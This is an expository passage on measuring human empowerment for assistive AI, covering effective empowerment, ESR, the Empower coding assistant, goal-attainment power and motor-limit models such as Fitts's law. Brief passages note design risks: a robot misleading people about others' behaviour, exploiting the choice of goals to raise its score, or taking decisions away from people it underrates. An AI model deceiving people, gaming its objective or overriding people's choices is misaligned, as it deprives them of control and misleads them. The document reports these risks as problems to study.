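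That is true for a pilot who can fly. A longer horizon wouldn't correct AvE's estimate, because random thruster commands would rarely land the craft safely however long the simulation ran. Similarly, on the open grid, a person can walk 100 cells from their starting point in 100 moves, while a random walker typically ends up about nine cells away. A longer horizon gives a useful estimate of a person's future options only if the simulated person can pursue a plan, so an assistant that looks further ahead needs a better model of how people choose.

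## The view that only what people actually do should count

Random rollouts poorly model a person who can plan. Effective empowerment replaces them with a record of what people actually do, and it does not search for the best possible pattern of action.

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, use the example of a hiker to distinguish potential from effective empowerment. A hiker on a peak where many trails meet has high "potential empowerment", the paper's term for channel capacity, even if the hiker never leaves the peak. Effective empowerment is high only when hikers actually take different trails down.

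Researchers sometimes disagree about which of the two a method measures. Yang and colleagues describe AvE as an approximation of effective empowerment, while *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* lists it among the methods that aim for the highest possible value. Both descriptions are defensible, because random rollouts estimate the effective empowerment of someone who acts at random.

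### Limits that nobody has to list

The main attraction of effective empowerment is that a person's limits show up in their behaviour. A wheelchair user doesn't climb stairs, so an assistant gains nothing by clearing the way to a staircase. Nobody types the secret key to a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, so the money in it doesn't count either. A stiff shoulder or a fear of lifts also changes what a person does, so it counts even if no designer thought of it. Foresight shows up in behaviour too, but random rollouts miss it.

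The measure can also leave out influence that the person has no use for. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two interfaces for a person who has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. One interface blocks all four goals but lets the person flip seven switches unrelated to the goals. The other freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal.

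The switches give the person eight choices at each step, counting the choice to flip nothing, so the channel capacity is 9 bits. The useful interface has a capacity of only 3.70 bits, so an assistant that maximised capacity would choose the switches. But someone who heads straight for their goal ignores the switches. If all four goals are equally likely, their actual actions carry 0 bits with the switches and 2 bits with the useful interface.

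There is also some evidence that effective empowerment tracks success. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated it for AI agents in text games and in web and tool-use tasks, and found that it correlated strongly with the agents' average performance. But capable agents may score well on both, so the correlation doesn't show that an assistant would improve someone's results by raising their effective empowerment.

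### Estimating it from behaviour

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* introduced a training method called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). A successor representation encodes which states tend to follow the current one.

The calculation starts when the person takes an action a in some state s. The method then picks a later moment at random. After each step there is a fixed chance, 1 − γ, of stopping, so the delay follows a geometric distribution. With γ = 0.9 the average delay is about ten steps. The person and the assistant carry on as usual in the meantime. If s⁺ is the state at the later moment, the information that the action carries about it is

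I(a; s⁺ | s) = average of log₂ [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)]

Suppose a cook standing in a doorway ends up at the stove 10% of the time overall, but 40% of the time after stepping left. Each case where the cook steps left and ends up at the stove counts as log₂(40%/10%) = 2 bits in the average. If the cook always steps left, the two probabilities are equal and each case counts as zero.

Effective empowerment adds up this information over time and gives later moments less weight:

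effective empowerment = average of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Because the reward counts later steps as well as the current one, an assistant can earn it by helping the person reach situations where their actions will matter. In one test, an assistant that considered only the current step did far worse.

Nobody can write down these probabilities for a real kitchen, so ESR estimates their ratio by contrastive learning. A neural network receives a state, the actions that the person and the assistant took there, and a set of later states. The network is trained to give the highest score to the one later state that followed. After enough training, the score approximates the logarithm of how much more likely a later state is after those actions than it is in general. A second network is trained on the same task without the person's action as an input. Subtracting the second network's score from the first's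 gives the log ratio in the formula, apart from a constant, and the assistant receives this difference as its reward.

ESR therefore works without a list of goals or a description of the person's body, but it needs a record of the person's actions, which can be hard to obtain outside a computer game.

The researchers first tested ESR in AvE's gridworld. With two blocks, ESR and AvE ended up about equally good, although ESR learned more slowly. With five to ten blocks ESR did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random. They then used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which the assistant carries ingredients and dishes for a simulated cook. The average rewards were:

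| Kitchen layout | ESR | Inferring the cook's rewards | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full. An assistant optimized only to finish a dish quickly would probably have gone to the fuller pot.

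The cook was a program trained to imitate recorded behaviour, and no real people took part. The researchers also didn't test whether the assistant adapted when some cooks had a limitation, such as a slow hand. The results show that the estimator works in larger environments than AvE could handle, but they don't test the claim that it detects limits nobody has listed.

### A guarantee that needs a model of the person

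High effective empowerment is useful to people only if it helps them get what they want. The ESR researchers prove a connection between the two in their Theorem 3.1:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / 2.718) × average reward

In other words, the person's average reward is at least 2.718/β times the square root of their effective empowerment. An assistant that raises effective empowerment also raises this minimum. The theorem makes several assumptions:

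- The person follows the Boltzmann choice model with choice precision β.
- Rewards are spread evenly over all states, so the person is no more likely to want one state than another.
- Every state is reachable, given enough time.
- The calculation looks far enough ahead, with γ close to 1.

Although ESR uses neither β nor a reward function, the guarantee applies only to a person who follows the Boltzmann model. Supporters of this view can measure empowerment without a model of how people choose, but they need one to explain why the measure is good for anyone. The theorem doesn't cover someone who regularly confuses two doors, because that person doesn't fit the model at any β. Even for someone who does fit, the guaranteed reward depends on β. The same effective empowerment guarantees ten times as much reward at β = 2 as at β = 20.

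The assumption about rewards is harder to accept, because people care a great deal about whether dinner burns and very little about which floor tile they stand on. Ji and colleagues, who include some of the ESR researchers, have since proved a guarantee that doesn't use the Boltzmann model. Their agent has a set of skills, learns what the reward is, and picks the best skill for it. Its average reward is then at least about half of the mutual information between skills and future states, measured with natural logarithms. But this assumes the agent chooses perfectly, which is no more realistic than the Boltzmann model's imperfect chooser.

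The newer guarantee also holds only when rewards are evenly spread. Ji and colleagues prove that without this condition, mutual information can be arbitrarily large while the agent gains almost nothing from it. The same can happen in a continuous world, where an unlimited number of distinguishable outcomes can fit into a tiny space. Being able to put a cup down in a million different spots within one millimetre would count as about 20 bits, even though nobody would want that ability.

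### Where a coding assistant should stop

Ellis and colleagues based their coding assistant on effective empowerment. Their method, Empower, determines how much code the assistant should write before it stops.

To make a training example, they take a finished program and cut it at a random point. A language model then calculates how likely the real continuation is, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole stretch so far. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch that satisfies

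−log₂ (likelihood of the stretch) < η

and then to stop. The threshold η sets how much uncertainty the assistant may write through.

Entropy puts an upper bound on empowerment because the programmer's next token can't carry more information about the future text than the token's own entropy. If the token is easy to predict, its entropy is low, so the programmer loses little influence when the assistant writes it.

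The bound doesn't show that the unpredictable parts are important. Whatever a programmer types usually stays in the program, so an arbitrary variable name can carry as many bits as a decision about how the program should work.

Ellis and colleagues set η to 0.32 in tests with a simulated programmer and to 4 in tests with real ones. A stretch of text must have a likelihood above 80% when η is 0.32, but only above 6.25% when η is 4. If every token had a probability of 87%, the assistant would learn to write one token under the first setting and 19 under the second.

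The researchers chose η = 4 because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer it. Training needed no human feedback, but the researchers needed it to decide where to stop.

The main study was double-blind. Each of the 18 participants worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with Empower. The other was the same model without this training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens.

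| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 people preferred Empower. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.031. The difference in relevance was not statistically significant.

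Participants accepted a higher share of Empower's suggestions, but Empower made fewer of them, so participants accepted about 17 on average, compared with about 21 from the untrained model. People may have liked Empower because it stopped in the right places, or because it interrupted them less and gave them less to read. A third assistant with equally short suggestions and randomly chosen stopping points would have helped separate these explanations.

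The threshold is also based on the assumption that the programmer could have written any code that a language model can predict, so the assistant only saves them typing. In a summary for general readers, Ellis and colleagues describe the training text as text that the model "is confident every human would write".

Code that is easy for a language model to predict can be hard for a beginner to write. For example, a beginner may not be able to write, or even read, a standard line that sorts a table by its second column. The assistant writes that line because it is predictable and then stops, perhaps exactly where the beginner doesn't know how to continue. An expert with an unusual style has the opposite problem. Their routine code is hard for the model to predict, so the assistant leaves them to type it.

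The training programs, which were supposed to reveal people's limits, weren't a record of human behaviour either. Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 questions from a programming competition site, each with a solution written by Gemma, another language model. The method could also use programs written by people.

### A test with four doors

The panel with four buttons, each opening the door to a different room, shows a more basic difficulty. Someone who always wants the library and always presses its button has an effective empowerment of 0 bits, while someone who presses buttons at random has 2 bits, even though both have the same channel capacity.

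Every press opens its own door, so the mutual information here equals the entropy of the presses. It is lower when people have a settled purpose and higher when they are indifferent, confused or have unsteady hands. If the assistant's log records only which buttons were pressed, someone who always aims for the library but slips three times in ten has 1.36 bits. Curing the tremor would reduce this to zero.

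An assistant could lock the other three doors without reducing the library-goer's score. If it also took the labels off the buttons and the person had to guess, their score would rise from 0 to 2 bits, even though they would reach the library only a quarter of the time.

The usual answer is to average over many goals. Theorem 3.1 does this by drawing the reward at random, either from the goals that one person might have or from the goals of a whole population. Suppose the person is equally likely to want each of the four rooms. Someone who always presses the right button now presses all four equally often, and so has 2 bits. But averaging gives everyone else 2 bits as well:

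| How the person presses | Reaches the wanted room | Bits with one fixed goal | Bits averaged over four goals | Bits about the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 25% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 48% | 1.83 | 2.00 | 0.17 |
| Boltzmann, β = 3.3 | 90% | 0.63 | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| Always correctly | 100% | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Always one room too far to the right | 0% | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

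(For the last person, the room after the fourth is the first.)

With one fixed goal, effective empowerment falls as people get better at reaching that goal. With four goals, it is the same for all these people. The last column shows what Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happens. They show that the averaged figure always equals goal revelation plus the randomness that remains once the goal is known. For β = 1, that is 0.17 + 1.83 = 2.00.

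Goal revelation credits settled purpose and ignores aimless variety. But to calculate it from records of behaviour, the assistant would have to know which room the person wanted each time, and empowerment was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

The mistake in the last row doesn't lower goal revelation either. This person has the buttons mixed up and never reaches the room they want. An observer who knew about the mix-up could still work out the intended room from the room the person reached, so the outcome reveals the full 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no function of goal revelation can guarantee that people reach their goals. But if people reliably reach their goals, the outcomes must reveal a lot about those goals.

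How much this matters depends on the environment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, and simulated people who always took the action most likely to achieve their goal. For such people, effective empowerment averaged over goals is the same as goal revelation. Goal revelation averaged 85% of channel capacity, and the two measures picked the same best state in 58% of the environments. The disagreements were mostly small, since the state with the most goal revelation ranked at the 98th percentile for capacity on average. But these environments had no useless switches or mixed-up buttons, which makes agreement more likely.

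Averaging also works less well over time. The proof of Theorem 3.1 measures what each action adds to the person's earlier actions. If someone keeps the same goal and always presses the right button, the first press reveals the goal and adds 2 bits, and later presses add nothing. Similarly, someone who goes to the library every day for a year would have all of their effective empowerment on the first day.

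Averaging over a population can hide restrictions too. If four people can each open only one door, and each a different one, their combined record of presses looks the same as that of four people who can open every door but prefer different rooms. Both groups have 2 bits, although nobody in the first group has any choice.

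## The view that human limits should be modelled explicitly

Effective empowerment, averaged over several goals, is the same for someone who always reaches the room they want and someone who never does. Channel capacity is also the same for both. A measure that distinguishes them must account for a person's goals and how well the person pursues them, and supporters of explicit modelling want to include both in the calculation.

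An explicit model can also predict what happens in situations nobody has recorded. An assistant deciding whether to install a new control panel has no log of anyone using it, but it can use a model of how the person chooses to estimate how they would manage. The model's assumptions are open to inspection, so anyone who thinks the assistant overrates the person can look for the number responsible and dispute it.

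The approach also deals with the stair fence more directly than channel capacity does, because the model includes a child's tendency to fall. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to give someone the means to harm themselves only if it believes that the person most probably won't do so.

### Choosing with a limited number of bits

Many models of human limits draw on information-theoretic bounded rationality, which treats a decision as a trade-off between the quality of the result and the effort of working out what to do. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) counts Tishby and Polani's 2011 account of perception and action as part of this tradition. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) starts from the observation that perfectly rational decision-makers ignore the effort it takes to find the best action.

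The theory gives each person a default policy p₀(a), which is how they would act without thinking. Deliberation turns this default into a new policy p(a). The cost of deliberating is the divergence between the two, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The person then maximises

Σ p(a) V(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / p₀(a)]

where V(a) is the value of action a. To find the best policy, define

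q(a) = p₀(a) e^(βV(a)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the quantity to maximise becomes

(1/β) ln Z − (1/β) × (divergence of p from q)

Only the divergence depends on p. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so q is the best policy. To get q, multiply the default probability of each action by e^(βV) and rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. When β is zero, the person follows the default, and when β is very large, they almost always take the best action. If the default gives every action the same probability, the rule reduces to the Boltzmann choice model, as *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) points out.

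The same trade-off can be written as a limit. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes a person who gets the most value they can while keeping the processing cost within bounds. With four buttons, one wanted room and no habits, a limit in bits has the following effect:

| Bits of deliberation | Equivalent β | Reaches the wanted room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% |
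| 0.17 | 1 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 65% |
| 1 | 2.6 | 81% |
| 1.37 | 3.3 | 90% |
| 2 | unlimited | 100% |

The person can do surprisingly well with one bit. They could also use a bit to rule out two of the wrong rooms and guess between the remaining two, but they would succeed only half the time. The theory assumes that people make the best possible use of their limited capacity. Real people may not, so a model with the correct limit in bits can still overestimate their ability.

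The default matters as much as the limit. Suppose someone presses the library button 70% of the time out of habit and each of the others 10% of the time. They need 0.17 bits to reach the library with 90% reliability, but 2.54 bits, about 15 times as many, to reach the kitchen equally reliably. An assistant that accounted for this person's β but not their habit would underrate their ability to reach familiar goals and overrate their ability to reach unfamiliar ones.

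### Keeping only a few plans

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv applied a limit of this kind to empowerment. Their "impoverished empowerment" keeps only a limited number of action sequences, whereas the standard calculation uses all of them. In *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, a thesis that includes this work, Anthony (2017) argues that no organism could devote a computer's resources to a problem, and that a plausible measure should therefore respect similar constraints.

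On the open grid, sequences of ten moves can end in 221 different cells, which gives 7.79 bits of empowerment. Someone who can keep only four plans in mind has at most 2 bits. Without chance events, any four plans with different end points reach this maximum. If wind can blow the person a few cells off course, it becomes hard to tell from the final cell which of two plans with nearby end points was followed, so the best four plans end far apart, such as those that go straight north, south, east and west.

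The limit also makes long horizons practical to compute. Suppose an agent keeps its four best plans, tries each of the five possible next moves after every plan, and then cuts the list back to four. Over ten moves it examines 185 candidates. But it may discard a useful plan too early, such as a detour to fetch a key, which looks useless until the agent reaches the locked door.

Anthony later combined these extensions with a measure of similarity between the futures that two action sequences lead to. In one test, an agent with no goal used the combined method to pick strategically different actions in a box-pushing world inspired by the puzzle game Sokoban. Anthony compares the resulting behaviour to what a human might try. This comparison is a judgement about how the behaviour looks, and it gives little evidence of how many plans a person considers.

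Limiting the number of plans doesn't solve the assistant's problem on its own. With four plans and no chance events, a closet with four reachable cells scores the same 2 bits as the open field. The calculation also keeps the four plans with the most influence, which may not be the ones the person thinks of or has any use for.

### Counting goals by how reliably a person attains them

In Heitzig and Potham's approach, the robot needs a model of what a person would do in pursuit of each goal they might have, so it doesn't have to guess which goal is the real one. A goal here is a set of states in which the person has what they want.

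The model gives the person's chance of attaining each goal, which the robot calculates step by step:

- If the goal already holds, C = 1.
- If the interaction has ended without it, C = 0.
- Otherwise, C = γ × the average value of C in the next state.

γ is again the discount factor. If someone has to make two correct choices in a row, gets each right 90% of the time and has no second chance, then with γ = 0.99 their C is 0.99² × 0.9², or about 0.79. Heitzig and Potham derive the general shape of this calculation from axioms, such as the requirement that C is zero only when the person can't reach the goal. The axioms allow other formulas too, and Heitzig and Potham call using a discounted probability a "pragmatic choice".

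They then combine all the possible goals with the formula that also scored the menus:

power = log₂ Σ C^z

Each part of the formula comes from a further requirement:

- Labels make no difference, unreachable goals add nothing, and a goal with the same C in two situations doesn't affect which one ranks higher. This leads to a sum over goals.
- Reliable control counts for more than unreliable control. This means that the function of C inside the sum must curve upwards.
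- Multiplying every C by the same factor never changes which situation ranks higher. The function must then be a power of C, with z above 1.
- Power in two unrelated situations adds up. The chance of attaining a goal in both is the product of the separate chances, so the two sums multiply, and a logarithm turns the product into an addition.

The preference for reliability is the easiest to dispute. With z = 2, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits. Suppose an assistant could get someone to the library and the pool half the time each, or to the library 90% of the time and the pool 10%. Counting only these two goals, the measure scores the second option higher, at −0.29 bits against −1. The person has almost lost access to the pool, but the axioms don't treat that loss as a special harm.

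The estimate also depends on the list of goals. If the assistant counts each of eight chairs in the library as a separate goal, a person who can reliably reach every chair and the other three rooms has 3.46 bits instead of 2, though their abilities haven't changed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion and suggest deriving the goals from the possible states of the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could exploit the choice of goals to raise its score.

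### A person with habits and beliefs

Any model that says what a person would do for each goal can go into this calculation. Heitzig and Potham offer an example in which the person acts out of habit with probability ν and otherwise follows the Boltzmann choice model:

p(a) = ν × habit(a) + (1 − ν) × Boltzmann(a)

This resembles the rule that reweights a default policy, but the two make very different predictions when an option is dangerous. For example, someone may want to go to the kitchen but often go to the library out of habit. In the first row below, their default is to choose the library 70% of the time and each other room 10% of the time. In the second, they act out of habit 20% of the time, and the habit always takes them to the library. Both rows use β = 3.3. The kitchen has a value of 1 and the other rooms 0, except that the library has a value of −1 when it is full of smoke.

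| Model | Goes to the kitchen | Goes to the library | Goes to the library when it is full of smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted default | 75% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Mixture with habit | 72% | 23% | 20% |

On ordinary days an assistant would need many observations to tell the models apart, but their predictions about the smoke differ by a factor of more than 20. Someone who sees the smoke probably behaves more like the first model, and someone walking absent-mindedly more like the second. Heitzig and Potham let ν vary with the situation, which could fix the problem, but the assistant then has to estimate how ν varies.

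The model also includes what people believe about one another. A driver who expects others to keep to the right will do so too, which gives a robot designed to preserve people's power a reason to keep to the right as well. The robot predicts the driver's actions from the driver's beliefs, but uses its own expectations about traffic to predict whether the driver will arrive.

Some parts of the model aren't meant to be realistic. The 2025 version assumes that people expect the robot to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say this is "not for realism". The assumption gives the robot a reason to make commitments, such as labelling its buttons.

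Suppose the robot can do task A or task B, and the person wants one of them. With unlabelled buttons the person has to guess, which gives −1 bit when z = 2. If the robot does A without asking, the person has 0 bits. If it labels the buttons and the person presses the right one 90% of the time, they have 0.70 bits, so the robot labels the buttons.

This works only if the robot rates the person's ability highly enough. If it expects them to press the right button less than about 71% of the time (a β of about 0.9), the labelled buttons score below 0 bits. The robot then does better by its own measure if it picks a task itself, so underrating the person can lead it to take the whole decision away from them.

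Once the model includes people's beliefs, the robot can also change those beliefs. Heitzig and Potham point out that the robot might mislead people about how others will behave if the false beliefs helped those people attain their goals. They suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about others and what others actually do.

### How the measure relates to channel capacity

In Proposition 3, Heitzig and Potham compare their measure of power with channel capacity in a situation with a single choice, where every outcome is a possible goal. If z = 1 and the person is fully rational, power is never lower than channel capacity.

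The four buttons illustrate this. A fully rational person whose hand slips one time in ten attains each goal with probability 0.9, so their power is log₂ (4 × 0.9) = 1.85 bits, and their capacity is 1.37 bits. The proof uses a reference distribution in which each outcome's probability is the person's best chance of producing it divided by the sum of those best chances, here 3.6. No action can make an outcome more than 3.6 times as likely as the reference does. An action therefore can't carry more than log₂ 3.6 bits of information, which is the person's power.

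The axioms require z to be above 1, which narrows the guarantee. At the preferred value of 2, a rational person whose hand slips half the time has a power of 0 bits and a capacity of 0.21. For values above 1, Heitzig and Potham prove a weaker result, in which capacity is first reduced by a penalty for unpredictable outcomes.

Even at z = 1, the bound fails for someone who makes choice errors. A person with steady hands and β = 1 has a capacity of 2 bits but reaches the room they want only 47.5% of the time, so their power is log₂ (4 × 0.475) = 0.93 bits. Heitzig and Potham conclude that capacity corresponds, in a sense, to a fully rational person.

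Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, even for people with limits, a person's power guarantees a minimum amount of goal revelation when no outcome satisfies two goals at once, and that goal revelation can't exceed channel capacity. For the person with β = 1, the minimum at z = 1 is 0.17 bits, exactly what their presses reveal. But the guarantee applies to the person as modelled, so a robot that assumed β = 3.3 would calculate a minimum of 1.37 bits for someone whose actions reveal only 0.17.

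### Where the numbers would come from

The most obvious objection is that somebody has to supply β. Heitzig and Potham suggest that it could vary with the situation and that a robot might estimate it from observations. As an example, they cite research that classifies mental workload from recordings of brain activity. Knowing that someone is under strain is useful, but the robot would still need to work out how often they will press the wrong button. Estimating β from observed choices is also difficult, because a low β can look like a weak preference.

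The measure gives β a fixed scale, because the values in the Boltzmann rule are chances of attaining a goal, which always lie between 0 and 1. However, modelling the same person can still require very different values of β for different tasks.

Suppose someone who gets 90% of button presses right, and so has β = 3.3, is standing at the open door of the library. Each second they can walk in or wait. With γ = 0.99, waiting for one second barely lowers their chance of success, so the model predicts that they will walk in only 52% of the time. Most people who want to go in just do so, and for the model to predict this 99% of the time, β would have to be about 460. An assistant that learned this value from watching people walk and then used it to design menus would conclude that practically no menu is too long.

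The model makes this mistake because it predicts errors only from how much they set the person back, while people also avoid obvious errors that would set them back very little. Here the mistake hardly affects the person's power, because they get inside soon enough either way. It becomes serious when the assistant applies β to a different kind of decision.

It is also unclear what stays constant when the assistant changes the task. A fixed β sets the trade-off between deliberation and reward, and a person may deliberate less when doing so increases their reward less. In the menu example, the person with β = 2 uses 0.67 bits to choose from six options but only 0.19 bits to choose from 54, as if they had largely given up.

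If the person instead has a fixed budget and still uses 0.67 bits on the long menu, they succeed 26% of the time rather than 12%. With z = 2, the long menu then gives them 1.83 bits, more than the 1.09 bits they have with six options, whereas under a fixed penalty per bit it is worse than no choice at all. Choices from six-option menus fit both descriptions equally well, so the assistant would have to vary the menu's length to find out which is right.

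Even with known parameters, the model may not give a single prediction. When a person can return to the same situation, how well they choose now depends on how well they expect to choose later. Heitzig and Potham construct a case in which one good action lets the person stay and collect a reward again, and one bad action ends the game. At β = 0.275 the equations have three solutions, in which the person takes the good action 52%, 59% or 72% of the time. Someone who expects to choose badly later sees little reason to stay in the game, which makes the expectation come true. The 2026 version avoids the problem by assuming that situations never recur, which limits where it applies.

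In 2025, Heitzig and Potham warned of "wishful thinking" and named the habit, how often it is followed, β and the beliefs about others as the parameters most at risk. Their robot doesn't always take the top-ranked action. This limits the damage from an inflated score but doesn't correct the model that produced it.

These objections are serious, but the other two views also rely on assumptions about how people choose. Modelling human limits explicitly requires researchers to state their assumption, so they can at least notice a mismatch such as 3.3 at the buttons and 460 at the door.

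### Evidence so far

The case for goal-attainment power is mostly mathematical. Heitzig and Potham prove results about small, stylised situations and make predictions about behaviour, which they call hypotheses. Their examples involve no real people, and they choose the values of β and ν by hand.

The 2025 version includes one simulation, in which a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal, and the robot didn't know what the goal was. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn useful behaviour from the measure. The simulation doesn't test the model of human limits, because the simulated person was built from the same model, and opening a locked door would help someone with almost any β.

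In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on estimating the measure at larger scale and validating it empirically. It does not appear to have come out by early November. Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and colleagues published further theory that month.

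## How much motor noise, precision and reaction time change the estimate

The choice precision β is hard to measure, but psychologists have measured the speed and accuracy of simple movements since the 1950s. An assistant can therefore draw on better data about how people move than about how well they choose. Limits on speed and accuracy change an empowerment estimate a great deal in some situations and hardly at all in others.

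### Hitting a button

In 1954 Paul Fitts found that the time people need to reach a target depends on how far away it is relative to its width. *Reinforcement learning control of a biomechanical model of the upper extremity* gives Fitts's law in its usual modern form:

movement time = a + b log₂(D/W + 1)

D is the distance to the target and W is its width. The constants a and b depend on the person and the device. The logarithm is the difficulty of the movement in bits.

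Suppose the four buttons are each 2 cm wide and 30 cm from where the person rests their hand. The difficulty is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. With a = 0.1 seconds and b = 0.15 seconds per bit, a press takes 0.7 seconds, which gives 5.7 bits per second.

These are not bits of empowerment, because a press selects one of four rooms and so carries 2 bits however hard the button is to hit. The table compares this person with someone whose hand is less steady (b = 0.45), for small buttons and for buttons 10 cm wide. It leaves out misses and the time to bring the hand back.

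| Person and buttons | Time per press | Fitts's bits per second | Bits of room choice per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady hand, small buttons | 0.7 s | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Steady hand, large buttons | 0.4 s | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Unsteady hand, small buttons | 1.9 s | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Unsteady hand, large buttons | 1.0 s | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Larger buttons nearly double the rate at which either person can choose rooms, but they slightly lower the rate measured in Fitts's bits. An assistant that maximised Fitts's bits would therefore make the buttons small. An assistant that measured its horizon in presses would score all four rows the same.

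Speed is also meaningless without an error rate. *Perceived Cost and Intrinsic Motor Variability Modulate the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off* notes that Fitts kept misses below 5%, and that his law appears only when the error rate stays constant. If every miss opens a wrong door, a person who takes 0.7 seconds and misses 4% of the time has a channel capacity of 2.4 bits per second. If they hurry, taking 0.5 seconds and missing 10% of the time, their capacity rises to 2.7 bits per second, even though they end up in the wrong room more than twice as often.

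### Deciding which button to hit

The person also needs time to decide. The Hick–Hyman law, which two psychologists established in the early 1950s, says that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of equally likely alternatives:

reaction time = a + b log₂ n

With a = 0.2 seconds and b = 0.15 seconds per bit, choosing among four buttons takes 0.5 seconds and choosing among 64 takes 1.1 seconds. The longer menu takes about twice as long but carries three times as many bits, so estimates based on the law favor long menus.

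The Boltzmann choice model made people look less capable because it holds the time fixed and lets errors increase. The Hick–Hyman law describes practised choices in which people take longer and seldom make errors. Real people both slow down and make more errors, so a capability model that includes only one of these effects will give wrong estimates for anyone who shows the other.

The slope also varies with the task. In *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), people watched a sequence of stimuli and responded to each with one or two keys. Each additional bit of information added 32 milliseconds to their reaction time, about a fifth of the value assumed above. Reaction times also varied consistently even when every step carried the same amount of information. So an assistant can't apply one textbook slope to every menu.

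### Noise that grows with effort

Most explanations of Fitts's law start from noise in the motor system. Harris and Wolpert proposed in 1998 that this noise is signal-dependent, meaning its standard deviation grows in proportion to the strength of the command to the muscles. A fast movement needs strong commands, so it ends less accurately. Harris and Wolpert calculated which movements would end with the least scatter, and the results reproduced both Fitts's law and the smooth way people move their eyes and arms.

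This form of noise changes which kinds of help are worth giving. Suppose a person slides a marker along a track with a single push, and each zone of the track has a different effect when the marker stops there. When the person aims for 20 cm, the stopping point has a standard deviation of 1 cm. The assistant can lengthen the track, and each zone should be wide enough to catch about 95% of the pushes aimed at it.

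| Track | Zones if scatter is always 1 cm | Zones if scatter is 5% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 40 cm | 8 (3.00 bits) | 10 (3.32 bits) |
| 5 to 80 cm | 18 (4.17 bits) | 13 (3.70 bits) |

Both models fit what the assistant saw at 20 cm. But the first predicts that the longer track adds 1.17 bits, and the second predicts 0.38. Collecting more pushes at 20 cm would not help the assistant choose between them.

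Signal-dependent noise may not fully explain the speed-accuracy tradeoff. *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling reveals that motor planning variability contributes to the speed-accuracy tradeoff* combines a detailed model of muscles and bones with recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for targets. It finds evidence that the motor plan varies from one reach to the next, before any noise in the muscles. This affects where the channel should begin when estimating empowerment. If A is the target the person has in mind, the channel includes both planning variation and muscle noise, but if A is the motor plan, the calculation leaves out planning variation, just as it leaves out slips when the assistant logs only the buttons pressed.

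### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people produce about 10 bits of behaviour per second, while their senses take in about a billion. One of their examples is a typist who types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10.

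The estimate depends on what counts as a different outcome. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) notes that pressing a different key changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not, so only the choice of key adds information.

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports their view that unconscious control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei accepted the argument for conscious tasks, but told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate".

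Even conscious behaviour doesn't always stay near 10 bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites research in which speech carried about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. The rate is similar across languages because those spoken faster carry less information per syllable.

For empowerment, the importance of this criticism depends on what the future state at the end of the channel includes. If it is the text on a screen, 10 bits per second is a reasonable check on the result. If it includes the position of every joint, a person exerts a lot of control just by staying on their feet, and the assistant needs to use a much higher limit. An assistant that guards against falls may need to include joint positions.

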